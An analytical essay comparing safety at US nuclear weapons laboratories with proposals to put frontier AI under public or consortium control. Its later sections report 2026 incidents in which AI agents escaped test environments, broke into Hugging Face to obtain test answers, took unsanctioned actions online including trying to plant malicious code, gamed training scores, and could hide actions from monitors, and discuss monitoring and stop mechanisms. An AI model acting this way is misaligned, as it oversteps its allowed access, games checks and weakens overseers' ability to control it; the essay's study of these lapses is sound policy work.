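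The public has also lost access, because the board paused publication of its inspectors' reports. The board attributed the pause to a review of sensitive information it was conducting with DOE, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In September a bipartisan committee of New Mexico legislators unanimously approved letters calling the loosening of safety rules and the obstruction of oversight an "urgent threat", according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). The dispute over Nevada was still unresolved when Neugeboren (2026) described it on November 23 in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

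Trump had announced no nominees to the board by July 2026, although the White House requested $45 million for it, $3 million more than Congress had provided that year. In November the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) still criticized the White House for failing to nominate enough members. Lee's term ends in October 2027. A member can stay longer only to preserve a quorum, so if nobody joins her by then, the board will have no members.

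The board's staff remain active. On October 28, 2026, plutonium residue caught fire in a sealed enclosure at the Savannah River Site and burned for 45 minutes. The board reported that the extinguishing system had failed to put out the fire and had released chemicals into the room, injuring a worker. La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab* adds that the workers were handling far more material than in earlier runs, and that some emergency responders lacked the badges needed to get through security. A board with one member can evidently still investigate and publish, at least in a serious case, but DOE decides whether to act on the findings.

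### The case against more oversight

The Safety Board costs little to run. Its budget for fiscal 2026 is $42 million, and the estimated $1.5 billion cost of the burst waste drum of 2014 would fund it for about 35 years. But the board was already fully established in 2014 and did not prevent that accident. Its budget also excludes what DOE spends answering its questions and following its advice. Strengthening PF-4's ventilation, for example, would have cost far more than the board itself. A regulator that could compel DOE to act would probably have cost DOE even more, and some of that money might have done more good elsewhere.

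Adding overseers can also lead to conflicting instructions. In 1989 Energy Secretary James Watkins began sending large groups of auditors, known as Tiger Teams, to DOE's sites. A manager who faces many inspectors may work on whatever the latest one complained about and neglect a larger hazard that nobody has mentioned. This is a good reason to have one regulator with stable rules, but a weaker reason to leave the job with DOE, which organized those inspections.

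Output fell sharply in the same years. Rocky Flats, which had made the country's pits, stopped production in 1989 and never resumed. Someone who thinks the nuclear deterrent depends on a steady supply of weapons could reasonably count this as a serious drawback of closer scrutiny, though the audits were only one of several causes. Federal agents had raided the plant that June over suspected environmental crimes, it had serious safety problems, and the end of the Cold War soon reduced the need for new weapons. A safety regulator is also supposed to close a plant that is too dangerous to run.

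Independent overseers have their own failings. Reviews of the Safety Board in 2018 found that quarrels among its members had damaged its work and staff morale. The board has since addressed 36 of 41 recommendations on its management, and staff satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024.

Naval Reactors is stronger evidence against blaming self-regulation for the weapons laboratories' record. It sets and enforces its own safety requirements, NRC does not license its reactors, and the Safety Board has no authority over it. Its excellent reputation suggests that self-regulation can work when the regulator is strong enough. DOE has struggled to match its expertise and strict central standards, so DOE needs outside oversight more than Naval Reactors does.

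### Insulation from correction

Markets correct companies crudely, but they give outsiders ways to act on a bad safety record. Customers can leave, lenders can demand better terms, and a competitor with a safer plant can show that the work can be done better. Nobody can do any of this to PF-4. Freedom from competition therefore protects laboratories from being replaced when they are careless, as well as from being undercut when they are careful.

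An outside regulator can provide some of the correction that is missing when DOE is owner, customer and regulator. New Mexico regulates the chemical hazards of Los Alamos's waste, and after a drum of that waste burst in 2014, the state obtained a settlement from DOE worth more than $70 million. The state has no similar authority over nuclear safety inside PF-4, the laboratory's plutonium facility.

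Public ownership does not make this gap inevitable. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that supplies electricity across much of the South, has long had little competition in its region, but it needs NRC licenses for its reactors, as other utilities do. In 1985 it shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems. It had to satisfy the NRC before restarting them, and Browns Ferry, its largest nuclear plant, did not produce power again until 1991.

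## Proposals to place frontier AI in public or consortium hands

A public owner can answer to an outside regulator, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does, or largely regulate itself, as DOE does. Proposals to put frontier AI in public hands also differ on who would regulate the developer, and on how much competition would remain. Some would allow only one developer in the country, or in the world. Others would have the public own shares in several companies that keep competing.

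### A single American project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines the most complete takeover, a scenario in which the US government gathers all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project under its direct control. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens.

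The government might not have to buy any companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of materials and services and compel firms to accept defense contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project could use the act to monopolize the computing power that the largest models need, although she acknowledges disagreement over whether this would work in practice. Private developers could then stay in business but would be unable to train frontier models.

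Her main argument about insulation from competition is that a single national project could set one list of thresholds for adding safeguards or halting work, without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore them. AI companies have published frameworks that commit them to take these steps when a model shows certain dangerous abilities, but competition may undermine these commitments. She notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

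Her plan combines the absence of rivals with internal checks. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, but increasingly senior people would have to approve any extension of the halt. Before each new stage, such as the start of training or the first use of a model inside the project, the staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. It serves a similar purpose to the safety basis of PF-4. But she thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause at some point.

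A board of civilian experts would vote on each safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests the Safety Board as a model for choosing its members, but wants Congress to give the new board binding authority, more like the NRC's. The new board would then have the power the Safety Board lacks, but a president could still leave seats empty. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority for the most consequential decisions. If that meant two-thirds of the sitting members, the votes needed would fall from four on a full board of five to two on a board that had shrunk to three.

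### A joint venture under the Department of Energy

Samuel Hammond proposed an earlier and looser arrangement in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture overseen by officials in DOE or another civilian agency. The companies would continue their ordinary business, and restrictions would depend on the risk of the work.

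- Low-risk work, such as building products on existing models, could continue as before.
- For medium-risk work, such as training models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, companies would have to disclose their plans confidentially and accept safety tests and outside audits. They could not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run it.
- The riskiest training could take place only in government-owned data centers, which an air gap would cut off from outside networks.

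Hammond wanted the venture to prevent an arms race between the companies, but he did not want the venture itself to slow down. He proposed that the government build models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that it would learn about their dangers years in advance. By his figures, the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, or 120 times his upper estimate for training GPT-4. He thought several billion would be enough for the venture. He accepted some risk that it would suddenly produce a dangerous superintelligence, and preferred to find out under controlled conditions.

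His venture would therefore reduce commercial rivalry while speeding up the most dangerous research. It would also give the government the conflicting roles that DOE has at Los Alamos. The government would own the secure data centers, supervise the work in them and have models trained for its own use.

### Failed companies as national laboratories

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should turn the two companies into public agencies if investors give up on them. They say the companies may never be sustainably profitable, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors.

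The proposal would split each company in two. One part would be responsible for innovation and would resemble a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The other would run the data centers like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on its prices. Schneier and Sanders expect the public laboratories to be more open and to waste less computing power on duplicate training runs.

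Supporters of nationalizing two AI companies if they fail argue that the founders of both set out to develop AI safely and that market incentives then pulled them off course. This is close to the claim that competition makes organizations careless. But the nationalized companies would still face rivals, including Google, Meta and Chinese developers, unless those failed too. Public money would remove their need for profit but not their desire to keep up. Congress might not restrain them, since it has demanded more plutonium pits from Los Alamos.

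The comparison with national laboratories also leaves unclear who would run a public AI lab. Schneier and Sanders want agencies that pay their researchers in line with the civil service, whereas contractors hire and pay the staff at nearly all of DOE's laboratories. A contractor could offer higher salaries, but hiring one would raise the same questions about fees, contract competition and divided responsibility that have troubled Los Alamos.

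### A multinational consortium

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which share its costs. Several proposals for a "CERN for AI" borrow this arrangement but have different aims. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else, but companies could still build narrower systems.

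The CERN for AI that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described in February 2025 would consist of public-private computing centers that help European scientists and companies build large models. These centers would add competitors, so they would not provide any safety benefit that comes from shielding developers from competition.

If every country complied with the moratorium, the consortium proposed in 2023 would face less competition than any national laboratory, because it would have no commercial or foreign rivals. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the moratorium. If one major power stayed out, the members would have a reason to hurry. CERN has faced less of this pressure because a particle accelerator offers a country much less military or commercial advantage than frontier AI might.

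### Public shares, charters and contracts

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18, 2026, that would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies the tax to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centers and related work. These companies would have to separate their AI business from any other business.

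Seven commissioners, including one with expertise in AI safety and one representing public safety, would manage and vote the shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress provided. They would have to promote public safety, but also workers' welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. With exactly half the votes, they could block many decisions but would need other shareholders' support to pass one.

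The companies would go on competing, and the public would have a financial interest in their success. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. The senator's office estimates that value at $7 trillion, which would make the yearly payout $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a long safety pause cut the companies' value by a fifth, the payout would fall by $70 billion, or about $200 a person. The commissioners could still vote for the pause, but they would be under some pressure not to.

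Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would leave AI companies in private hands but require them to obtain federal charters, much as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, developers would have to show in an isolated government testing facility that it was safe. Each company would also need an independent chief safety officer and a safety specialist on its board.

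Under charters, AI companies would still compete, but every American competitor would have to pass the same tests, which addresses the fear of being undercut. The framework is therefore closer to airline regulation than to a national laboratory. It is still only an outline and doesn't define "AI company".

The government can also gain control piecemeal, through contracts, security rules for staff and data, limits on customers and reviews of large training runs. In 2024 some researchers called this "soft nationalization" and thought it more likely than a full takeover, because the government could meet most of its security needs without owning anything. They also expected the government to avoid slowing American research unless rivals such as China agreed to similar limits. On that view, closer government control would not by itself make development more cautious.

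The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Owner | Operator | Rivals that remain | Regulator | Claimed safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single US project | Federal government | Government project, with contractors | Foreign developers | Expert board with binding powers | Stopping rules that no domestic rival can undercut |
| Joint venture under DOE | Companies own their businesses; government owns secure data centers | Companies, under federal officials | Companies in lower-risk work; foreign developers | The same federal officials | Less racing, and safer testing of dangerous models |
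| Failed companies as laboratories | Federal government; local or regional owners for data centers | Public agencies | Remaining private companies; foreign developers | Congress; utility rules for data centers | Freedom from investors' demands |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Member states | The consortium | None, if the moratorium holds | Member states | No race to build advanced AI |
| Senator Sanders's fund | Public and private shareholders, half each | Existing companies | All current rivals | Existing regulators; commissioners vote as shareholders | Power to block harmful decisions |
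| Federal charters | Private shareholders | Existing companies | Other chartered companies; foreign developers | New charter authority and Congress | Safety tests that every domestic competitor must pass |

### What the US government had done by December 2026

The national laboratories already have a large AI program, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) told DOE to build a platform that combines the laboratories' supercomputers and federal scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order set requirements for cybersecurity and user vetting, but gave DOE no power to own, license or stop a private AI developer.

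By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The projects apply AI to fields such as energy, space and biology, despite the title's mention of super intelligence. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that teams from laboratories, universities and companies usually keep ownership of their inventions and give the government the right to use them.

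Genesis depends on private AI companies instead of replacing them. Industry partners have promised $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 70 organizations have joined the Genesis Mission Consortium, a research partnership that does not own frontier AI. Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion request for DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft included about $468 million for related work across three offices.

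The Genesis Mission must also compete with other research for public money. Its director, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Trump has separately considered buying shares in AI companies, which he called a possible "partnership with the American public". TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported in June that his officials disagreed about what to do with the shares. The treasury secretary wanted to put them into investment accounts for children, and the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Either plan would mainly distribute wealth. Owning some shares does not put the government in charge of a company's safety decisions, although Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) called such plans nationalization.

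At the start of December, Congress was paying more attention to regulation than to ownership. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections and that House members from both parties had formed an AI safety caucus. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. In June TAG24 had given Senator Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, he will have to introduce it again.

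### Which reasons depend on insulation

The arguments for a single set of stopping rules, for an end to the companies' arms race and for freedom from investors all rest on the assumption that commercial rivalry causes the danger. Only safety arguments with that assumption depend on insulating AI development from the market. The other safety measures in the same proposals do not, since a law could require private companies to use air-gapped data centers, let staff halt a training run or submit safety cases to an expert board.

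Security is a separate reason for government involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop foreign states from stealing model weights. That could justify federal guards and secure buildings even if competition had no effect on safety.

Senator Sanders argues mostly from fairness and democratic control. In his view, companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the wealth and have a say in how the technology develops. He also wants the public to be able to slow it down, partly for safety. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, ties safety more closely to fairness and democratic control, warning that oligarchs control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives. Evidence that public laboratories have accidents would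 weaken some of these safety claims, but not the case for sharing the wealth.

A project to gain national advantage would have no commercial rivals, but its managers would still have a reason to hurry, which can conflict with safety. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Genesis order also describes a race for global dominance.

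### Objections to the designs

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object that a secret, centralized project would concentrate power in a few hands and destroy public trust. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she acknowledges that the two are hard to separate. She does not analyze the wider danger of concentrated power, though she points out that a handful of companies already hold much of it. A public project would at least answer to elected officials, but secrecy could make it harder for voters and courts to check what those officials did.

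Other opponents of government control doubt the case for it in general. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings similar calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a reason to ask for evidence, but such calls can still be right in a particular case, as with nuclear weapons, which few people would want private companies competing to sell.

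A national project could also intensify the race with China. Chessen and Martell warn that the United States might lose a contest that depends on huge investments in data centers and power plants, which China builds quickly. They prefer an open, civilian program like Apollo that would spread the benefits of AI widely and fund safety research. But Apollo was also a race against a deadline, so openness might reassure other countries without removing the pressure to finish first.

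Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that her own design has this problem. She writes that if safety tests were inconclusive, the project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of being overtaken by an adversary. She recommends a division to prepare for diplomacy and a separate effort, perhaps at Sandia, to develop ways to check that countries comply with limits on AI. These could make a joint pause possible, but other governments would still have to agree to one.

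Public ownership might also drive away skilled staff. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers unhappy with civil-service pay could leave for any private company that could still afford them. The loss would be greatest if the public laboratory had well-funded rivals. A single national project would leave researchers fewer places to go, but it might hire so many of the country's experts that too few independent ones remained to serve on its board or audit its work.

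Cost is another obstacle to a full takeover. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reported in June that investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Buying it at that price would cost about 800 times what the White House requested for DOE's AI and quantum office. Schneier and Sanders's plan avoids much of this expense by waiting for the companies to fail, but it offers no protection during the race before that.

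### How the proposals use the laboratories' history

Schneier and Sanders say that institutions like the national laboratories have produced "world-shaping innovations" in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power, but do not discuss the laboratories' accidents. Hammond likewise cites the Manhattan Project as an example of the government mastering a dangerous technology quickly. He favors DOE's AI office as an overseer because its mission already includes promoting trustworthy AI, not because of DOE's safety record. The White House order presents the laboratories' wartime origins as a model of urgency and ambition.

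Chessen and Martell mention nuclear safety, but to make a point about public opinion. They say nuclear power lost the public's trust even though it had caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years. That figure covers the power industry and leaves out the much larger number of accidental deaths in the weapons complex, though radiation caused few of those.

Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to addressing the laboratories' safety problems, because she wants a board with more power than the Safety Board. She describes the Safety Board's membership and legal powers, but not the repeated failures at PF-4 that its inspectors have reported.

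## How far the laboratory record carries over to frontier AI

The United States has no public project to build frontier AI, so the record of Los Alamos applies to frontier AI only by analogy.

1. The weapons laboratories handle severe hazards and have no commercial rivals.
2. Los Alamos, and at times Livermore and Sandia, still had serious safety failures.
3. The causes included overconfident experts, government deadlines and weak outside checks.
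4. A public AI project would probably share these causes.
5. Removing commercial rivals would therefore probably not be enough to make it safe.

Most of the doubt concerns the fourth step. A similarity between AI developers and the weapons laboratories is relevant only if it helped cause the laboratories' failures. Both use supercomputers, for example, but that has no bearing on safety.

The conclusion is also modest, because a public project could fall short of high reliability and still be safer than OpenAI or Anthropic. Judging that requires comparing how public and private projects actually operate, rather than comparing either with an idealized version of the other. Some evidence comes from July 2026, when two companies and a public body disclosed or discovered that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted outside their limits.

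### The lapses of July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. They also entered four accounts on other services. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and said that security staff at both OpenAI and Hugging Face had noticed the activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

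OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but an outside tester had left one open by mistake. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the correct setup of the test environment.

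The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own lapse that month. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions online against real people and organizations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

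AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, as testers commonly did, and had no real-time monitoring designed for this exercise. The behavior began on July 25. Staff noticed it on July 28 and shut down the runs within about an hour. AISI admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models became more capable.

AISI sells no AI models, so competition for customers can't explain the lapse. The lapse counts only partly against public operation, because private companies had built the models that misbehaved. But AISI chose the internet access and the monitoring, and, much like Anthropic, it relied on too few barriers. Nobody can tell from these cases whether public or private testers fail more often, because the companies' total numbers of comparable runs are unknown.

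### How long the companies stopped

OpenAI halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and let the work resume as it met stricter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practices tasks and learns from scores, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned RL run until August 28. Meanwhile, smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

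In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on October 1.

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the July incidents. In February it threw away three days of RL training after a model showed signs of gaming its scores. By spring, its staff were creating practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. After the July incidents it suspended outside cyber tests and paused the riskier RL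 tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

The companies have only partly disclosed what this cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the inference (the running of models) that it monitored. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of hardware and monitored everything, it could therefore do about a sixth less work. Its investors bear that cost, whereas taxpayers paid for nearly all of the 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos.

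Firms with rivals can therefore stop dangerous work, at least in part and at least for weeks. There is some evidence that they would have stopped for longer without rivals. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to keep releasing models but also to avoid another embarrassing incident.

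Los Alamos stopped for much longer than OpenAI. The last activities took ten months to return to normal after the 2004 stand-down, and parts of PF-4 stayed closed for nearly four years after 2013. A longer stop isn't necessarily more careful. Engineers can rebuild a software environment faster than a plutonium building, and PF-4 took years partly because its safety program was so weak. But OpenAI's September lapse came about three weeks after it restarted its largest run, so its first repairs had left gaps. In October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes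 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Four likenesses

Skilled staff at both the national laboratories and AI companies sometimes trust their own judgment over a procedure. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. In 2013, plutonium handlers at Los Alamos argued that a breach of a criticality limit should not count. Some skepticism is reasonable when an alarm is often wrong, and Anthropic is trying to make its warnings more accurate as well as harder to dismiss. A public AI project would have to hire many of the same experts, so this part of the laboratory record carries over well. The problem applies equally to private companies, so it is no reason to prefer them.

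Hazardous laboratory work and frontier AI development can both fail rarely but catastrophically. A manager who has never seen a criticality accident, or an AI system permanently escape human control, may conclude that the precautions are excessive. Near misses are the main way to correct that impression, and both OpenAI and Los Alamos have failed to act on them. AI developers can learn more easily from small failures, because they can run the same test thousands of times and see a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs, while PF-4 could never repeat a dangerous plutonium operation that often to find out what goes wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that such learning will be enough, because losing control of an AI system more powerful than people would be irreversible.

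The government might want powerful AI even more urgently than it wants plutonium pits. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a US project's ultimate goal would probably be to reach AGI before the country's adversaries. NNSA sets pit targets years ahead, but news of a foreign breakthrough could bring an AI deadline forward at short notice. The comparison with pit production is strong for a national project and much weaker for a consortium that includes every major power.

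Secrecy is a less certain similarity between the laboratories and AI companies. Weapon designs are classified, but for years anyone could read the Safety Board's weekly reports on leaks and fires at PF-4, so accidents can be made public even when the work is secret. AI companies also keep much of their research private, but Hugging Face was free to disclose the July break-in and did so before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. If a classified project kept its models away from outside customers and testers, fewer people would be able to reveal a failure.

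### Three differences

Analysts at PF-4 can calculate the multiplication factor, *k*, for a planned arrangement of plutonium and see how far it is from a chain reaction. AI developers have no equivalent figure. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

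Developers have test results instead. OpenAI reports that in one simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of tests, while the newer Astra never did. A result of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests. Both estimates would hold only for situations like the ones tested.

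This difference makes the laboratory record more worrying for a public AI project. Los Alamos repeatedly broke limits that its own analysts had calculated, and an AI project would often not know where its limits were. It also makes the good example of Naval Reactors harder to copy, since Schulman argues that high reliability depends on a well-understood technology. The rough notes in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* add that nuclear plants and aircraft carriers repeat roughly the same operations and soon discover their mistakes. They suggest that designing new aircraft might be a closer parallel to AI research.

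Plutonium also stays where it is unless someone moves it or a barrier fails. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a capable enough model might copy its own weights off its developer's computers before its training is complete. This is a reason to have fewer sites, because each additional developer is another place to guard. But it supports a single private developer as much as a public one, and a breach at the only site would expose the most advanced model.

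The third difference is how fast the hazards change. DOE's new nuclear safety order has been delayed for years, but most of PF-4's hazards have not changed much in that time. AISI had to rethink its precautions between one generation of models and the next, and was too slow. If reviews took as long as DOE's, a model's review would often be unfinished when its successor was ready. This is a reason not to copy the laboratories' procedures. It also explains why insulation from competition is attractive, since a project that controlled all frontier development could delay each model until its review was finished, while a company that waits today may be overtaken. But a public project could wait only if its owner let it, and DOE has often been unwilling to let work at PF-4 be delayed.

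### One project, two models to copy

If the government gathered all US frontier AI development into one project, it could run the project the way DOE runs Los Alamos or the way the Navy and DOE run Naval Reactors. Either way, the project would have public money and no domestic rivals.

| Question | If it copied Los Alamos | If it copied Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets its deadline? | Congress and the agency that wants the model | The agency that wants the model, but its managers cannot trade safety requirements for an earlier date |
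| Who can stop it? | Staff, the contractor's director or the agency; an outside board can only advise | A central technical office whose director serves eight years |
| Who pays for delay? | Taxpayers; the contractor may lose part of its fee | Taxpayers; the agency waits for its model |
| Who publishes its failures? | The contractor and agency, and an outside board if it has the members and access to do so | Mostly the project itself |

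Suppose that an agent breaks out of a test, and that repairs would take two months. Under the Los Alamos arrangement, the contractor can earn a fee of $50 million, of which $20 million depends on delivering the next model on time. Pausing for the repairs would cost the contractor that $20 million. If it carries on and there is a serious accident, it loses 90 percent of the whole fee, or $45 million. Judged on the fee alone, pausing is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious accident is above 20/45, or about 44 percent.

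If idle staff and computers cost the government $1 million a day, a 60-day pause costs it $60 million. If an accident would cost it $1.5 billion, as the burst waste drum did in 2014, the government should prefer to pause once the chance of an accident is above 4 percent. Between 4 and 44 percent, the government would gain from pausing, but the contractor would gain from carrying on. These figures are invented, apart from the cost of the accident and the size of the penalty for it, and fees seem to be a weak motive for laboratory staff. The government could also narrow that range by paying for safe pauses. But it may care more about the deadline than the money, in which case neither the government nor the contractor would want to pause.

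Under the Naval Reactors arrangement, the technical office would decide when to restart. A director with an eight-year term would be harder to rush than an official who expects to leave in two years, and the office would have enough experts of its own to question what the project's managers told it. The weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that no outside regulator licenses Naval Reactors. A copy of it would therefore depend heavily on the quality and honesty of one office, and if either declined, outsiders might not find out until a serious accident.

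Neither arrangement includes an outside body that can order a stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a binding board of experts, which would only partly fill this gap because it would belong to the project's leadership. She also recommends a channel through which technical staff could raise safety concerns and get them resolved. A representative would argue the case so that the person who raised it could stay anonymous. For emergencies, she suggests a direct line to the project's leaders, modeled on a US intelligence system that in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

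Even an hour may be too long to wait before stopping an AI agent. The first stop would have to be automatic, because an agent can do harm before an official reads a message. Anthropic now uses software that blocks an attempted escape before the agent's action takes effect, and then alerts a person. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. A public project could copy these measures, and would probably have to copy much else from the companies.

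### One laboratory is a small sample

Critics of this comparison can fairly say that one troubled laboratory proves little. Suppose one theory holds that 80 percent of laboratories insulated from market competition are reliable, and another holds that only 50 percent are. A laboratory picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being unreliable under the first theory and a 50 percent chance under the second. If it turned out to be unreliable, someone who had considered the two theories equally likely would become about 71 percent confident in the second.

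But Los Alamos attracts attention because of its troubles, so it isn't a random pick. Even if the optimistic theory is true, there is about a 98 percent chance that at least one of the 17 laboratories is unreliable, assuming each one's reliability is independent of the others'. Finding one therefore barely favors either theory. DOE's 2017 criticality review supports the critics, since Los Alamos was the only site to fall short.

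The Los Alamos record is better evidence of how organizations insulated from competition fail than of how often they fail. Investigators traced its lapses to causes that can arise without competition, such as poor training, vague authorization and too few criticality analysts. Planners of a public AI project can check whether their design would prevent these causes, whether or not Los Alamos is typical. Livermore and Sandia, under different operators, also had stoppages and accidents, which suggests that at least some of the problems are not peculiar to Los Alamos.

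### Whether ending the race is worth a mediocre operator

A supporter of centralization can accept all this and still favor a single project, arguing that several companies racing one another are more dangerous than one mediocre agency. Suppose five American companies each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. A single project with a lower risk than that would make the country safer, even if it were more than four times as dangerous as each company.

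This is a serious argument, and the faults of Los Alamos do not refute it, but it depends on the single project not making anyone else more dangerous. There might also be two foreign developers, each with a 2 percent risk. If the American project alarmed them into hurrying, and each one's risk doubled to 4 percent, the project would have to keep its own risk below about 5.8 percent to leave the world no worse off. If it also did as much risky work as the five companies had done together, its risk might start close to their combined total.

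The calculation also assumes that the companies cannot learn from one another. In July, Anthropic discovered its own incidents because a competitor had disclosed one. A single project would have no domestic peer to learn from, and a mistaken belief about safety could spread through all of its work. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving AI development as it is.

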